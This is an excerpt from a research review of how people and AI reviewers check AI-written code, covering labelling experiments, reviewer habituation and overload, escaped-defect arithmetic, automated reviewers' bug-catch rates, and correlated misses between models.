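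The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some treated the prompt as a specification and kept checking the code against it, while others read it first to learn what the code was for. Part of the extra time may have come from reading and using the prompt, which participants without the label couldn't do. A label that said only "AI-generated" might therefore add less time, but it would also give reviewers less information.

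At Microsoft, the number of comments was the only direct sign of reviewers' effort, and neither label changed it. Three of the four snippets contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues compared the number of comments, not whether the comments identified the bugs. Some participants left no comments even on the faulty snippets, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one, and a required comment on a variable name counted the same as one that identified a serious fault.

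### Defects found

Two experiments came closer to measuring what reviewers catch. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people at a university three Java programs containing errors made by GitHub Copilot, and told half of them that Copilot had written the code. Those 14 did better at checking and repairing it, searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. The other 14 often didn't realise that an AI model had written the code.

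This is the clearest evidence that knowing about AI authorship can help, but it comes from a small group that included twelve people who had only just finished an introductory Java course. The researchers also asked everyone to check and repair the code, which suggested that something was wrong with it, whereas a reviewer at work usually has to decide whether there is a problem at all.

A larger experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), studied a decision more like those in real reviews. On GitHub and similar sites, someone can respond to a reviewer's comment by proposing a small revision, which others can accept with one click. The researchers showed 385 participants a code change with one such revision, either correct or incorrect. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision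 to a person or to AI.

Because the researchers knew which revisions were correct, they could count wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections. The label had no statistically supported effect on either. Participants accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the researchers found no firm evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect of the label. If half the participants saw each label and about half accepted the revision, a difference of ten percentage points would have had only an even chance of reaching statistical significance. Khojah's participants spent extra time on complex code with an AI label, but Singh, Sovrano and colleagues found that complexity led people to accept more wrong revisions. The extra time may not make up for the extra difficulty, so teams may do more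 good by keeping changes simple than by labelling them.

### What reviewers say they do

Practitioners report a much larger effect than these experiments found. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by human developers and those generated mainly by AI. 64.9% had less initial trust in the AI-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more.

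Their standards for approval differed as well:

| Respondents' answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
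| Partly rewrite difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The figures for blocking are the shares of respondents who said they typically block a pull request when they can't resolve a doubt in time. They don't mean reviewers block 43.9% of AI-written pull requests.

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65.0%, against 52.1%), even though fewer accepted tests as sufficient. A reviewer can learn something from running an agent's tests without treating a pass as proof. Respondents described different checks for AI-written code, but on average they named about three methods of checking difficult logic in both cases.

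Respondents were more cautious about AI-written code in only some respects. About half kept the same main criterion for approval, and missing tests were an equally common reason to pause a review of AI-written or human-written code. When Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written pull requests harder to approve, 158 respondents gave reasons, some more than one. The most common, from 64 of them, was that the model lacked the project's context, such as its business rules or earlier design decisions. Code that looked right but was subtly wrong came next, with 46 mentions, followed by the size or volume of the changes, with 42.

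The questionnaire may have exaggerated the contrast. Respondents saw the human version of each question first, then the AI version on the same page, and knew that the survey compared the two. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected more caution towards AI, although more than a third reported equal or higher trust in AI-written changes.

### Why stated caution and measured behaviour can part

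The experimenters keep the code the same and change only the label, whereas the survey respondents are probably thinking of AI-written pull requests they have seen, which may be larger and less well explained than those from colleagues.

Suppose a reviewer ignores labels and blocks 60% of large, unclear changes but only 5% of small, clear ones. If 20% of human-written changes and 50% of AI-written changes are large and unclear, the reviewer will block 16% of the human-written changes and 32.5% of the AI-written ones. This reviewer could truthfully report blocking AI-written changes about twice as often, even though changing only the label in an experiment would not affect their decisions. The difference in the survey could therefore be entirely reasonable.

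Reviewers also know little about what they look at. Butler and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the profile pictures on pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so. In Khojah's experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said that their criteria didn't change with the label, but they still tended to glance at the labelled passages or the prompt. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right and reported paying little attention to AI-labelled code unless there was time to spare, but the eye tracker showed that the manager spent longer on that code.

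That example goes against the usual assumption that people exaggerate how careful they are. Other participants did exaggerate, saying they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly when the eye tracker showed only that they had looked at it for longer. Since self-reports can overstate or understate how careful reviewers were, a manager can't correct for the error just by discounting what they say.

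Reviewers who intend to be more careful with AI-written code may also fail because they don't know how. Khojah and colleagues found that companies have policies asking for extra care with such code but don't explain what the reviewer should do. Participants improvised. Those with more trust in AI concentrated on style and consistency, while those with less trust checked the logic. At the online shop, a reviewer who trusted the agent's logic might spend the extra time on naming conventions and miss the wrong time zone.

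Choosing "block until resolved" on a questionnaire also has no consequences, whereas blocking a change at work can delay a release and annoy a colleague. Everyday practice can fall far short of such caution. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of people who use AI-generated code themselves, only 25.0% of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code, and nearly all had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. These respondents were checking code for their own use, so they may be stricter when they review a colleague's pull request. Their answers are also self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

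### Large changes under real workload

None of these experiments measured how many defects reviewers catch in large AI-written changes during a normal working day. The tasks were small. Khojah's files averaged 77 lines, and the labelled passages had at most 25. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues tested a single proposed revision, and Tang's participants worked on blocks of tens of lines. A coding agent can change many files at once, and a reviewer who reads each one carefully could still miss a fault in how two of them interact.

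The conditions were also unusually favourable in some ways. Participants had set aside time for the task, knew that researchers were studying them and had no other pull requests waiting within the experiment. But they had less help than reviewers normally do. Khojah's participants had no tests to consult, and participants at Microsoft couldn't discuss the code with its author. It's therefore hard to say whether reviewers at work would catch more or fewer faults.

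Putting a false AI label on human-written code isolates the effect of the label well, but it leaves out the mistakes that models typically make. A label might be more useful on real AI-written code than on Khojah's files if those mistakes are unusually plausible, or if the label makes reviewers look for the right kind of mistake. The form of the label also needs testing, because Butler and colleagues used a plain sentence, but coding agents now often add a standard co-author trailer.

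A company could answer much of this with an experiment on its own pull requests. It could label a random half of its AI-written changes as AI-written, plant known faults in some changes from each half, and count how many of those faults reviewers catch, with an automatic block to keep them out of the product. It would also have to measure how many sound changes reviewers reject and how long each review takes. If reviewers catch 50% of the planted faults without the label, the company would need about 390 faulty changes in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise to 60% with it. A large company could do this, but it would take up reviewers' time and require them to agree in advance to some deception.

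The company would probably have to repeat the experiment as its use of AI grows. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. Reviewers may also begin to assume that unlabelled code came from a model. At a company where AI writes nine changes in ten, that assumption would usually be right, and reviewers would learn little from the label.

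## Whether reviewers grow less careful as AI-written changes pile up

An experiment with labels lasts about an hour, but a reviewer at a company may read agents' changes every working day for years. If most of those changes are sound, the reviewer may start reading them less closely, which would make a fault like the online shop's wrong time zone more likely to reach customers. Whether reading less closely is a mistake depends on why the reviewer does it.

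### Vigilance, complacency and habituation

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has three terms for this problem. The first is vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them as the session went on. This decline happens within a single sitting, so a reviewer might miss more on the tenth pull request of an afternoon and recover by the next morning.

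Automation complacency means checking a machine's work too little because it is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called this kind of overreliance "misuse" and the opposite mistake, ignoring automation that works well, "disuse". Complacency doesn't need time to build up, since a reviewer who has heard that an agent is excellent may trust it too much on the first day.

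Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening, as when people stop getting up for a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. In code review, it means that repeated exposure leads reviewers to put less effort into inspecting changes than the quality of the code justifies. It develops over weeks or months. It is hard to distinguish from complacency in review records, because both appear as quicker approvals with fewer comments.

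### Justified trust and overload

Reviewers may also read less because the code has improved. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault, each fault that escapes review creates 20 hours of work, and ten more minutes of reading raise the chance of catching a fault by ten percentage points. Those ten minutes save 12 minutes on average (0.10 × 0.10 × 1,200), so they are worthwhile. If only one change in twenty has a fault, they save just six minutes, so the reviewer should stop sooner. That reviewer has adjusted sensibly to better code, even though the records show less scrutiny.

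Overload is a simpler explanation. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read in the same time has to spend less time on each, whatever they think of the code.

| Explanation | What scrutiny depends on | What the data would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | How often incoming changes are faulty | Experts who recheck a random sample from each month find fewer faults in the code as submitted |
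| Overload | How many changes are waiting | Scrutiny falls on busy days for human-written and AI-written changes alike, and recovers when the queue shrinks |
| Habituation | How many similar changes the reviewer has already seen | The same person catches fewer faults after 200 changes than after 20, with code of the same quality and a queue of the same length |

Researchers could plant known faults in code to see whether a reviewer catches fewer of them over time. This would not show whether the decline is reasonable, because a reviewer who has good reason to read less will also miss more planted faults. Researchers therefore also need an independent measure of the incoming code's quality, which none of the large studies of review records has.

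### The same reviewers over seven months

The most direct evidence on habituation comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026), which covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in popular open-source projects between January and July 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

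| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The table compares each person's earliest and latest reviews, so it shows the change at its largest. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose only from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

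These are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, and one pull request can receive several. A reviewer who used to leave three comment-only reviews before approving a change, and now leaves one, would raise their approval rate from 25% to 50% while accepting the same code.

The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a September follow-up using the same data on agents' pull requests, reports no clear rise or fall in approval of human-written ones. Smaller changes would have been easier to approve, but the agents' changes didn't get smaller.

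The main weakness is that Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code over time. The agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer requests for changes. Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments points to habituation, because reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. That argument is weak because reviewers have less to comment on when the code has fewer problems.

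A better argument is that approval was more closely associated with each reviewer's experience than with the calendar date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more, because an updated agent improves for everyone at once. But each reviewer also gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects.

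Experience with an agent can also improve the code it produces. Agarwal and colleagues report that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. Someone who both instructs an agent and reviews its work may learn which tasks it handles well and how to describe them. Their later pull requests would then deserve approval more often, even if the agent had not changed.

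The September follow-up also examined 10,104 review comments and found that the later ones were about as long, specific and constructive as the early ones. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but a company that watched for vaguer ones as a warning sign would have seen no change. The authors describe the rise in approval as small, and their result doesn't independently confirm it because they reused the June data.

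The median wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's experience to 13.5 hours in the second. That count starts when the pull request opens, so it includes time in a queue. Overload would lengthen the queue, and Yu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as habituation under a growing workload.

### How many AI-written changes a person reviews

Habituation concerns how closely a reviewer reads, but a change may also get no human reader at all. In a May 2026 comparison, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. This looks alarming until one compares agents with people in the same projects:

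| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one human took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only humans reviewed it (share of reviewed pull requests) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI tool | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The share of pull requests without a review fell from 61.4% to 28.9% only because the researchers looked at a different set of projects. Within those projects, people took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but they did different things. In about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests, they told an AI tool what to do next, for example to fix a failed test. A person who wrote such a comment may have read the code carefully or may only have seen a red mark beside the test.

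The paper's counts work out to about 43 human comments of other kinds per 100 agent-written pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human-written ones. Even these include remarks such as "thanks". Duma and colleagues also had to treat pull requests without comments as unreviewed, so their figures can't distinguish approval without a comment on the code from no review. They didn't adjust for the size of the changes or compare earlier reviews with later ones.

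Agarwal and colleagues tracked review over time and found a trend that runs against growing carelessness. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the roughly 14% typical of human-written ones. This is compatible with the June findings on repeat reviewers, because a project can send more changes to reviewers while each reviewer reads less closely. But the researchers warn that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent is counted as an independent reviewer or as the author, which is debatable.

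*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source projects for AI research and development. Human review was generally rarer where there was more evidence of automation. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined. The authors take this as a sign of reduced attention, but the ratio would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers wrote as much as before.

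*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 manually inspected, merged pull requests from agents showed no round of feedback and no correction by a reviewer. Reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Reviewers are unlikely to be so much less careful with Codex. Codex users may settle revisions with the agent before they open the pull request, in which case the public record omits most of the checking.

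### A company that set out to double its output

Company records can show how reviewers respond to a sharp rise in code volume. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

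The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then, it had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a substantive review, which the researchers define as one with a comment written by a person, fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

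The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, but silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests because there were many more pull requests.

The totals suggest that each reviewer did about as much substantive reviewing as before, even though a smaller percentage of pull requests received a substantive review. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. The number with a substantive review rose from about 39 to 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to 245, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The researchers also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

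This fits overload better than habituation. Habituated reviewers would comment on fewer changes than before, but these reviewers commented on their usual number and approved the rest without comment. They also didn't seem less careful with AI-written code than with other code. After the mandate, pull requests with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and were no less likely to get a human review. This comparison is limited because the company decided which changes to label, and few were unlabeled by the end.

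Comments are only a rough measure of care, since a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without commenting. The study also covers only one company, which put no limit on its developers' use of AI.

Reviewers' own accounts also point to overload. In the survey by Newman and colleagues at a large multinational, 47% of respondents said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it had become less common. If they were reading less because they trusted the code, they would presumably be satisfied with how thorough they were. Code review left 56% feeling more drained than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One developer told the interviewers that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

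*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) includes a more extreme case from an online discussion, in which a developer described a team of six reviewers receiving 30 pull requests a day. The researchers found their 1,154 posts by searching for "AI slop", so the sample consists of complaints and can't show how common such workloads are.

### How more defects can escape from better code

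Even if reviewers respond sensibly to a larger workload, more defects may reach users. The number that escape review is the number of changes, multiplied by the share that are defective, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers miss:

**escaped defects = *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*)**

*N* is the number of changes, *d* is the share with a defect, and *c* is the share of defective changes that reviewers catch. The company's volume grew from 100 to 310, but nobody measured *d* or *c* there, so the rates below are invented.

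| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| Share with a defect | 10% | 5% |
| Defective changes | 10 | 15.5 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 40% |
| Caught | 6 | 6.2 |
| Escaped | 4 | 9.3 |

In this example, each change is about half as likely to be defective as before, and reviewers stop slightly more defects than they used to, but more than twice as many reach users. If reviewers had continued to catch 60% of defects, 6.2 would have escaped, so 2.2 of the 5.3 additional ones come from the higher volume and 3.1 from the lower catch rate. To keep the total at four, reviewers would have to catch about 74% of defects, more than they did when they had a third as many changes to read. Alternatively, the share of defective changes would have to fall to about 2%.

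An automated reviewer could make up some of the difference, and *c* would then be the share that people and software catch between them.

### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

A study by He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before, and that the share didn't rise when individual developers started using AI. If careless approvals had let much more bad code through, one might expect the company to revert more changes. The finding is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a team will usually revert a change that takes down the service within the hour.

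A lower revert rate is much weaker evidence that no more defects escaped than before. In the invented example, if every defective change that escaped were reverted, reverts would fall from 4% of changes to 3% while their number more than doubled, because the total number of changes grows even faster. The pattern was similar at the company, where AI use by April 2026 was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

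Many defects also never lead to a revert. The shop might correct its time zone mistake with a one-line change, and a coding agent makes such repairs easy. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times over the same range of AI use, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time to fix. They found no sign that developers followed AI-written changes with a bug fix within two weeks unusually often, but they could match the two changes only by author and repository, not by file. Counting reverts and checking for fixes within two weeks would both miss a defect that does no visible harm for months, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage.

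In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by AI agents, compared with 2.7% of those written by people. After adjusting for project and file type, they estimated that agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate.

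In the same projects, the estimated revert rate was 42% higher for agents' lines, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high. Reverts are too rare to determine from a study of this size whether the rates differ. A company that looked only at its reverts might conclude there was no difference, even though its developers were spending more time on bug fixes.

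Xia and Miller also compared the projects. Where the share of pull requests merged without review was ten percentage points higher, later commits changed or removed agents' lines at a rate about 6% higher, relative to people's lines in the same project. This might mean review prevents some later work. But projects that skip review may differ in other ways, and together, the project characteristics the researchers considered explained only about 6% of the variation.

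### When nobody can say what the code was for

Reviewers can also miss more defects without reading less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues describe how this might happen in a causal account of code review built from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. An AI model tagged passages in the texts, and the researchers then worked out by hand how the factors practitioners mentioned might affect one another. The account has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

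A heavier review load makes reviewers skim and wears down their motivation. Tidy, conventional code also makes them less careful, so they approve subtle mistakes because the code looks professional. Reviewers who are suspicious of AI-written code read it more closely, which takes more time.

Reviewers can also catch fewer bugs without becoming less careful, because the intent behind a change can be lost. A reviewer normally compares what the code does with what its author meant it to do. If an agent chose the server's time zone for the shop's discount check and the developer never thought about the question, nobody can tell the reviewer whether the choice was deliberate. The reviewer has to guess the purpose from the code, which then seems correct, and reading it more carefully doesn't help much. A session transcript may show that the agent considered the alternatives, but not what the business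 needed.

The account also includes a feedback loop in which reviewers who skim learn less about the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change to it. If this is right, a few months of overload could continue to harm reviews after the queue has cleared.

Agarwal and colleagues present these links as hypotheses for others to test. The texts show what practitioners believe, and they include advertising by companies that sell review tools and possibly some writing by AI models.

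The survey by Newman and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether the intent behind changes is being lost. In it, 49% of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. But 31% said they more often lacked the author's reasoning they needed for an effective review, and 33% said they lacked it less often. Asked about pull request descriptions, 47% said these now left out needed context less often, and 20% said more often. Models may be partly making up for the lost intent by writing fuller descriptions. A fuller description helps less if it only restates what the code does, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which agents' commit messages were better at describing a change than at giving the reasons for it.

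The evidence for the loops is equally mixed. 62% of respondents agreed that reviews felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. They were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

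## AI reviewers and the choice of which changes a human still reads

Many teams have responded to longer review queues by giving part of the reviewing to automated reviewers, AI systems that comment on pull requests or approve them. At the company that set out to double its output, automated reviewers came to review most pull requests, while the share reviewed by people fell. How safe this is depends on how many defects the automated reviewers catch and whether they miss the same ones as the model that wrote the code.

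### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is usually a coding agent with different instructions. It receives the pull request's title and description, the changed lines and a copy of the code base, then opens files and searches for related code until it is ready to write its findings. In tests reported in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), about 75% of the steps were reading and searching, and only 8% ran any code. An automated reviewer at the online shop would probably read the line that compares the dates, but it might never run the code with an order from Lisbon.

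The reviewer then ranks its findings by severity and drops the minor ones, because developers stop reading a tool that flags everything. Strict filtering can also remove reports of real bugs. When Yang and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to report more findings and then rank them, its first five findings covered about five percentage points more of the known bugs, at a similar cost. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the same instruction, since it already reported about twice as many findings.

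A bug at Anthropic shows how much code review depends on what the reviewer can see. On 26 March 2026 the company released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

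Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes how the company reran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now letting its reviewer read additional repositories. The result is encouraging but limited, because a test on changes already known to be faulty can't show how often the same set-up would raise false alarms on sound ones. The postmortem also attributes complaints to a lower default effort setting and an instruction to write shorter answers. Both were deliberate decisions that turned out badly, so a reviewer looking for coding errors might have found nothing wrong.

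### How many known bugs they catch

Yang and colleagues published the largest of the recent tests in October 2026. They wanted to find out whether a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision, is practical yet. They collected 1,000 past pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. The automated reviewers weren't told that there was a bug, and a panel of three models judged whether any of each reviewer's first five findings described it.

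The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped human review. A review cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

Results were up to 25.5% lower on another 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The shop's time zone mistake is also hard to see from the changed line alone, because the line looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that the shop sells abroad.

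In a benchmark of automated reviewers, 95.6% of runs by the six strongest models opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. Sometimes the pull request misled the models. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described behaviour that the code failed to produce. Coding agents write fluent descriptions, so this weakness matters more when a model wrote the code. The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

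### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Shen, Zhang and Wang ran a harder test in November 2026, using code that already looked finished. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, they gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those patches failed a stricter set of tests. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

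| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond the medium setting. The reviewers rejected only two to seven of the 35 correct patches, so their main error was accepting wrong ones. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 90.9% among those it accepts, which leaves about one accepted patch in eleven wrong.

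These acceptance rates may overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the original bug report judged that the report didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test enforced. Across all settings, the models accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong, so a team that merges on the verdict alone would miss the warning.

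### What developers do with AI comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from automated reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Automated reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. But they had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have pointed to real problems that the developer fixed in another way.

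AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. More than 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments tried to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something. A question like that could expose the shop's mistake even if the reviewer didn't suspect the code was wrong.

AI comments can also draw a human reviewer's attention away from serious problems. In a controlled experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, interpret the same result as a sign that automated support can draw attention towards easier problems.

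Developers' own impressions are more favourable. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, and 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. AI may be finding more minor issues, which could explain why people feel that quality has improved even if serious faults still get through.

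### Independence and shared misses

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes several ways a reviewer can be independent of the author, including context independence, where the reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the code, and model independence, where the reviewer is a different model. These terms describe how a team sets up the review. The team's goal is statistical independence, which means that a defect missed by one check is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second.

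Let *q* be the probability that each of two checks misses a defect, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same defects. Then:

**probability that both miss = *q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)**

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each check misses 30% of defects, the two together miss 9% when *r* is 0, 19.5% when *r* is 0.5, and 30% when *r* is 1, in which case the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

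Dividing by *q* gives *q* + *r* × (1 − *q*), the probability that the second check misses a defect that the first missed. This version suits code review because the author is the first check, and every defect in a pull request is one that the author missed. With *r* at 0.5, a reviewer that misses 30% of defects overall will miss 65% of those the author missed.

A model that reviews its own work is likely to have a high *r*, because any gap in its training affects both the writing and the reviewing. If it uses the server's time zone by default when it writes the discount check, it will probably not flag that choice when it reviews the code. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they can share gaps too. Shared instructions have a similar effect. If the task description never mentions customers abroad, an author and a reviewer who both rely on it may overlook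 them. Some defects are also hard to see, which raises *r* between any two reviewers, human or AI.

Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, with few possible wrong answers, so the figure for code could be quite different.

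A version of the formula for two checks with different miss rates gives a rough value of *r* for code review from the published counts in the two studies of automated reviewers.

| Pair of checks | First misses | Second misses | Both miss | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 at medium effort, then at high effort | 47% | 45% | 44% | 0.89 |
| Opus 5.5 at medium effort, Haiku 5.5 at high effort | 47% | 51% | 38% | 0.57 |
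| Human reviewers, Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 28% | 18% | 0.17 |

The first two pairs reviewed the same 55 wrong patches. Adding a high-effort review by Opus to the medium-effort one would have caught two more, for about 12 cents per review. Adding a review by Haiku, a smaller model, would have caught five more for less than one cent, but with up to four additional false alarms. Here, adding a different model helped more than adding effort, even though Anthropic makes both models. But the difference is only three patches. Some labels are also doubtful, and if a patch labelled wrong is actually sound, two reviewers who rightly accept it are counted as sharing a miss, which may inflate both values of *r*.

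The low value for people and Opus 5 comes from a different set of bugs. It is only a rough guide because the researchers drew half of that set from bugs that human reviewers had missed. Still, it suggests that people and models overlook different things.

Song tested whether reviews by two different models find more errors than two reviews by the same model, using 150 errors planted in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, and one by Claude plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Yang and colleagues also found no advantage in mixing models. Three combined reviews from the same model caught 60.8% of the bugs, and three from different models caught 59.8%.

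Choosing a different model can even make the code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counted how many programs went from failing to passing, or the reverse, after a review:

| Author | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | Codex (GPT-5.5) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
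| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 13 |

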